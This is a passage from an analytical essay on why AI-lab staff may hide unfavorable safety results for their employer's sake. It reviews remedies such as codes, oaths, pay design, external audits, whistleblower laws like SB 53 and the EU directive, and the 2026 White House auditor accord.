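| OpenAI's exit agreements | Yes | Yes for whoever drafted the terms; unknown for Altman | Yes | Unknown; no direct evidence | Aggressive but routine legal practice |
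| Board's charge against Altman | Disputed; yes if Toner's account is right | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Protecting his own control, or a personal conflict |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Arguably, by leaving out a relevant doubt | Wording chosen; intent to mislead unknown | Unknown | Unknown; mission reasons given only for the redactions | Honest misjudgment, or commercial secrecy |
| Anthropic's safety commitments | Disputed | Yes for the written policy; unknown for the alleged promise about the frontier | Yes, at least in effect | Mission reasons given; their real weight unknown | Competition and commercial pressure |

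## What reduces wrongdoing on an employer's behalf

The right remedy depends on why someone withheld information, and the public record rarely shows this for people at AI labs. A rule that mentions customers' safety might change the mind of an engineer who thinks leaving out failed tests is normal, but it won't do much about one who knows it is wrong and wants her bonus. Each step toward unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) has a plausible remedy, but researchers have seldom tested any of them on UPB itself, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of dishonesty.

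### Changing norms and challenging excuses

An employer could counter egoistic norms with rules that specify who outside the organization is at risk and what the employer owes them. "Send the customer every test result, because people work next to these valves" leaves the engineer much less discretion than "act with integrity". Nobody appears to have tested whether such wording reduces UPB, and codes of conduct have a mixed record. In 2008, Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of business codes. Of those studies, 35 percent found that codes worked and 33 percent found no significant effect.

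The evidence for honesty oaths is better. In an experiment published in 2024, 21,506 British and American participants played a game in which they could evade tax, some of them after taking one of 21 oaths. Ten of the oaths increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But people who evaded the tax kept the money for themselves, so the experiment did not test wrongdoing on an employer's behalf. An engineer who hides a failed test for her company's sake might not think an oath against cheating applied to her unless it mentioned failed tests.

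Ethics training is meant to reduce moral disengagement, for example by teaching people to notice when they are calling a lie "selective communication". The closest thing to a test is a randomized trial in British and Greek sports clubs, published in 2021. Sessions on morality lowered athletes' moral disengagement and their stated likelihood of doping, but sessions that only gave information about doping worked about as well, so challenging the excuses may not have caused the improvement. Merely reminding people of morality seems to achieve little. In a 2018 replication with 4,674 participants, those who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before a chance to cheat claimed to have solved slightly more puzzles than those who recalled books.

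### Professional loyalty and pay

Identifying with a profession may weaken an employer's influence, as the surveys of engineers and accountants suggest, but a well-known experiment suggests that occupational loyalty can also increase dishonesty. In 2014, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal had 128 employees of a large bank toss coins in private, with payment depending on the results they reported. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2 percent winning tosses, compared with 51.6 percent for those asked about their leisure. Other researchers later did not find the same effect among bankers in other regions.

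Reminding people of their occupation probably reduces wrongdoing only if the occupation has a norm of candor and a way to punish members who violate it. A civil engineer who refuses to falsify a report can tell her manager that doing so would put her license at risk. A safety tester at an AI lab can't make that argument, because testing a frontier model doesn't require a license.

Changing how people are paid has some experimental support, though again the evidence is about selfish cheating. In 2010, Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon paid people to make words from scrambled letters and let them score themselves. People who earned a bonus for reaching a target overclaimed more than people who earned a fixed amount per word, but were no more productive. An AI lab could therefore avoid tying a tester's bonus to a launch date, and could bar her from selling shares until a hidden failure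 would probably have come to light. Neither change would affect a tester who hides a failure because she thinks her lab must win.

### Making concealment harder

Reporting lines and audits don't depend on persuading the wrongdoer. The evidence for reporting lines is mostly observational. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that American companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This may be because reports let managers fix problems early, or because employees report more in companies that are already well run.

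Outside audits have the strongest evidence of any remedy here. It comes from a field experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and her colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some of the plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate their effects, but it suggests that an auditor's value depends heavily on who chooses and pays him.

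A smokestack's emissions are easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. If an auditor and a lab disagree about whether a model is dangerous, nobody can settle it by measuring again.

### Why appeals to loyalty or the mission can backfire

Asking staff to remember the mission or do right by the company may not reduce misconduct, because they still have to decide what the mission requires, and devoted employees may already think it requires hiding a failure. In experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, loyal people were more honest than others until someone stressed the competition. A chief executive who asks for loyalty and warns about rivals in the same memo could therefore undo the appeal.

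Reminders of a good cause also have unpredictable effects. They made Chilean officials more candid but List and Momeni's workers lazier. For charities, de Bruin Cardoso (2025) recommends weighing the mission against legal and ethical standards, including outside ones. She also recommends codes of conduct and whistleblowing procedures, but cites no test of whether they reduce the halo effect.

An appeal would probably be safer if it included a sacrifice the company would accept, such as "we would rather launch late than leave a failed test out of a report". Staff would have more reason to believe it if the company had recently launched late for that reason.

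### Safety culture is not a component

Even together, these remedies may not produce an organization in which people speak up and managers listen. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, examine disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and warn AI companies against treating safety culture as a component to install. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions themselves.

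Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly that the cold made launching more dangerous, but their warnings did not determine the decision. Kroll and colleagues argue that a concern makes a difference when the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, instead of reopening the argument each time. Appointing an official critic isn't enough either, since in experiments they cite, an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic.

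One example of a prior agreement that works is the "error budget" that engineers set at large websites. A site that aims to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team can delay new features without having to persuade anyone that reliability matters. Executives can usually overrule the team, but only at some disadvantage to themselves. A lab could similarly agree that any failed biological test delays a release by two weeks. That would protect a tester who reports a failure, but it would also give a tester devoted to the lab a stronger reason to hide one, so the lab would need an independent record of the tests.

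These lessons come only from cases that ended in disaster, so they don't show how often rushed or secretive organizations avoid it. The Challenger engineers' problem could arise at a lab whatever one thinks about superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the lessons because Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on existential risk from future AI, as some lab employees may do.

### Speaking up at AI labs

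In June 2024, shortly after the reports about OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated.

The signers asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and for a culture in which staff could criticize the company openly as long as they didn't reveal trade secrets. Their last request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous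 debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) recommended whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

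These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who edits reports for regulators may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law. One failed test may not amount to a specific and substantial danger, so a colleague who reports that it was left out is more likely to be protected if leaving it out also breaks the act. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that violating the framework can cost a company up to $1 million, but that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

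SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A lab can't excuse a misleading statement just by showing that its staff believed in what they were doing, because the statement must also be reasonable.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2, 2026, it has covered reports of AI Act violations. It protects whistleblowers whatever their motives, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can also go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But many people who build and test frontier models work in California or London, and it isn't clear how much the directive helps them.

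### What the companies promise

For a 2025 assessment, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Scores for speaking up varied more than most. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 percent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75 percent. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't promise not to retaliate. Most of the others scored 10 percent or less.

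Anthropic promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the responsible executive to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But its reporting process covered only violations of its own safety policy, so a tester who thought the policy was too weak could not have used it to say so. Anthropic also replaced its framework while the researchers were writing, so the scores may not describe the current version.

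The researchers scored what companies promise in writing, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Most worryingly, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all scored zero on that criterion. A company that makes it safe for employees to raise a concern can still cut the same concern out of an evaluator's report.

### The auditors due by December 31

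On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for four layers of control: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

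The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and they are due to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The experiment in Gujarat lends this objection some support, because these companies will choose their auditors much as the polluting plants did.

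The auditors may also miss misconduct by staff. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that describes their task as monitoring "model safety". An auditor could examine a model carefully without asking whether staff left a result out of a report about it.

Amodei's proposal goes further by placing outside evaluators inside the company. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that the evaluators will go for drinks with the staff and find their new friends hard to criticize. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (both spoke to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). An evaluator who starts saying "we" about the lab has begun to identify with it, and could come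 to excuse its omissions as its own employees do.

Amodei says that Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question still. Chiodo adds that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because even a million documents can be useless to them.

### When staff sincerely believe the company is right

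Even a strong whistleblower law won't produce a report unless at least one person suspects that something is wrong. Suppose the safety tester leaves the failed test out of her report because she is sure outsiders would misread it. She won't call a hotline, because she doesn't think anything is wrong, and if her colleagues agree with her, they won't either.

An auditor can catch omissions even if nobody at the lab has doubts, but he needs the right records. Suppose the lab ran 200 tests and staff left one failure out of their report. An auditor who checks a random 20 of the 200 has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If staff left out ten failures, his chance of finding at least one rises to about 66 percent, so spot checks are much better at catching repeated omissions than a single one. If he picks his 20 from a list the staff wrote, he will never find a test they left off it. He would do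 better to compare their report with an automatic log of every test, which would expose even one omission.

The August risk report shows how access can help. METR could compare Anthropic's private and public wording only because the company had shown it both.

| Arrangement | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" commitments | Concerns of people who have doubts but fear losing their equity | Omissions that everyone involved thinks are right |
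| SB 53 | A risk employee's report of a grave danger or a violation of the act | Lesser omissions, and those nobody reports |
| EU whistleblower protections | Reports of AI Act violations, including from contractors and former staff | Omissions nobody reports, and perhaps those known only to staff outside the EU |
| Companies' own reporting lines | Violations of the company's safety policy | Weaknesses in the policy itself |
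| Auditor who reads only finished reports | Missing procedures and contradictions | A failed test that never reached the report |
| Auditor with automatic logs and access to staff | Missing results and slanted wording | Tests nobody ran, and misjudgments the auditor shares |
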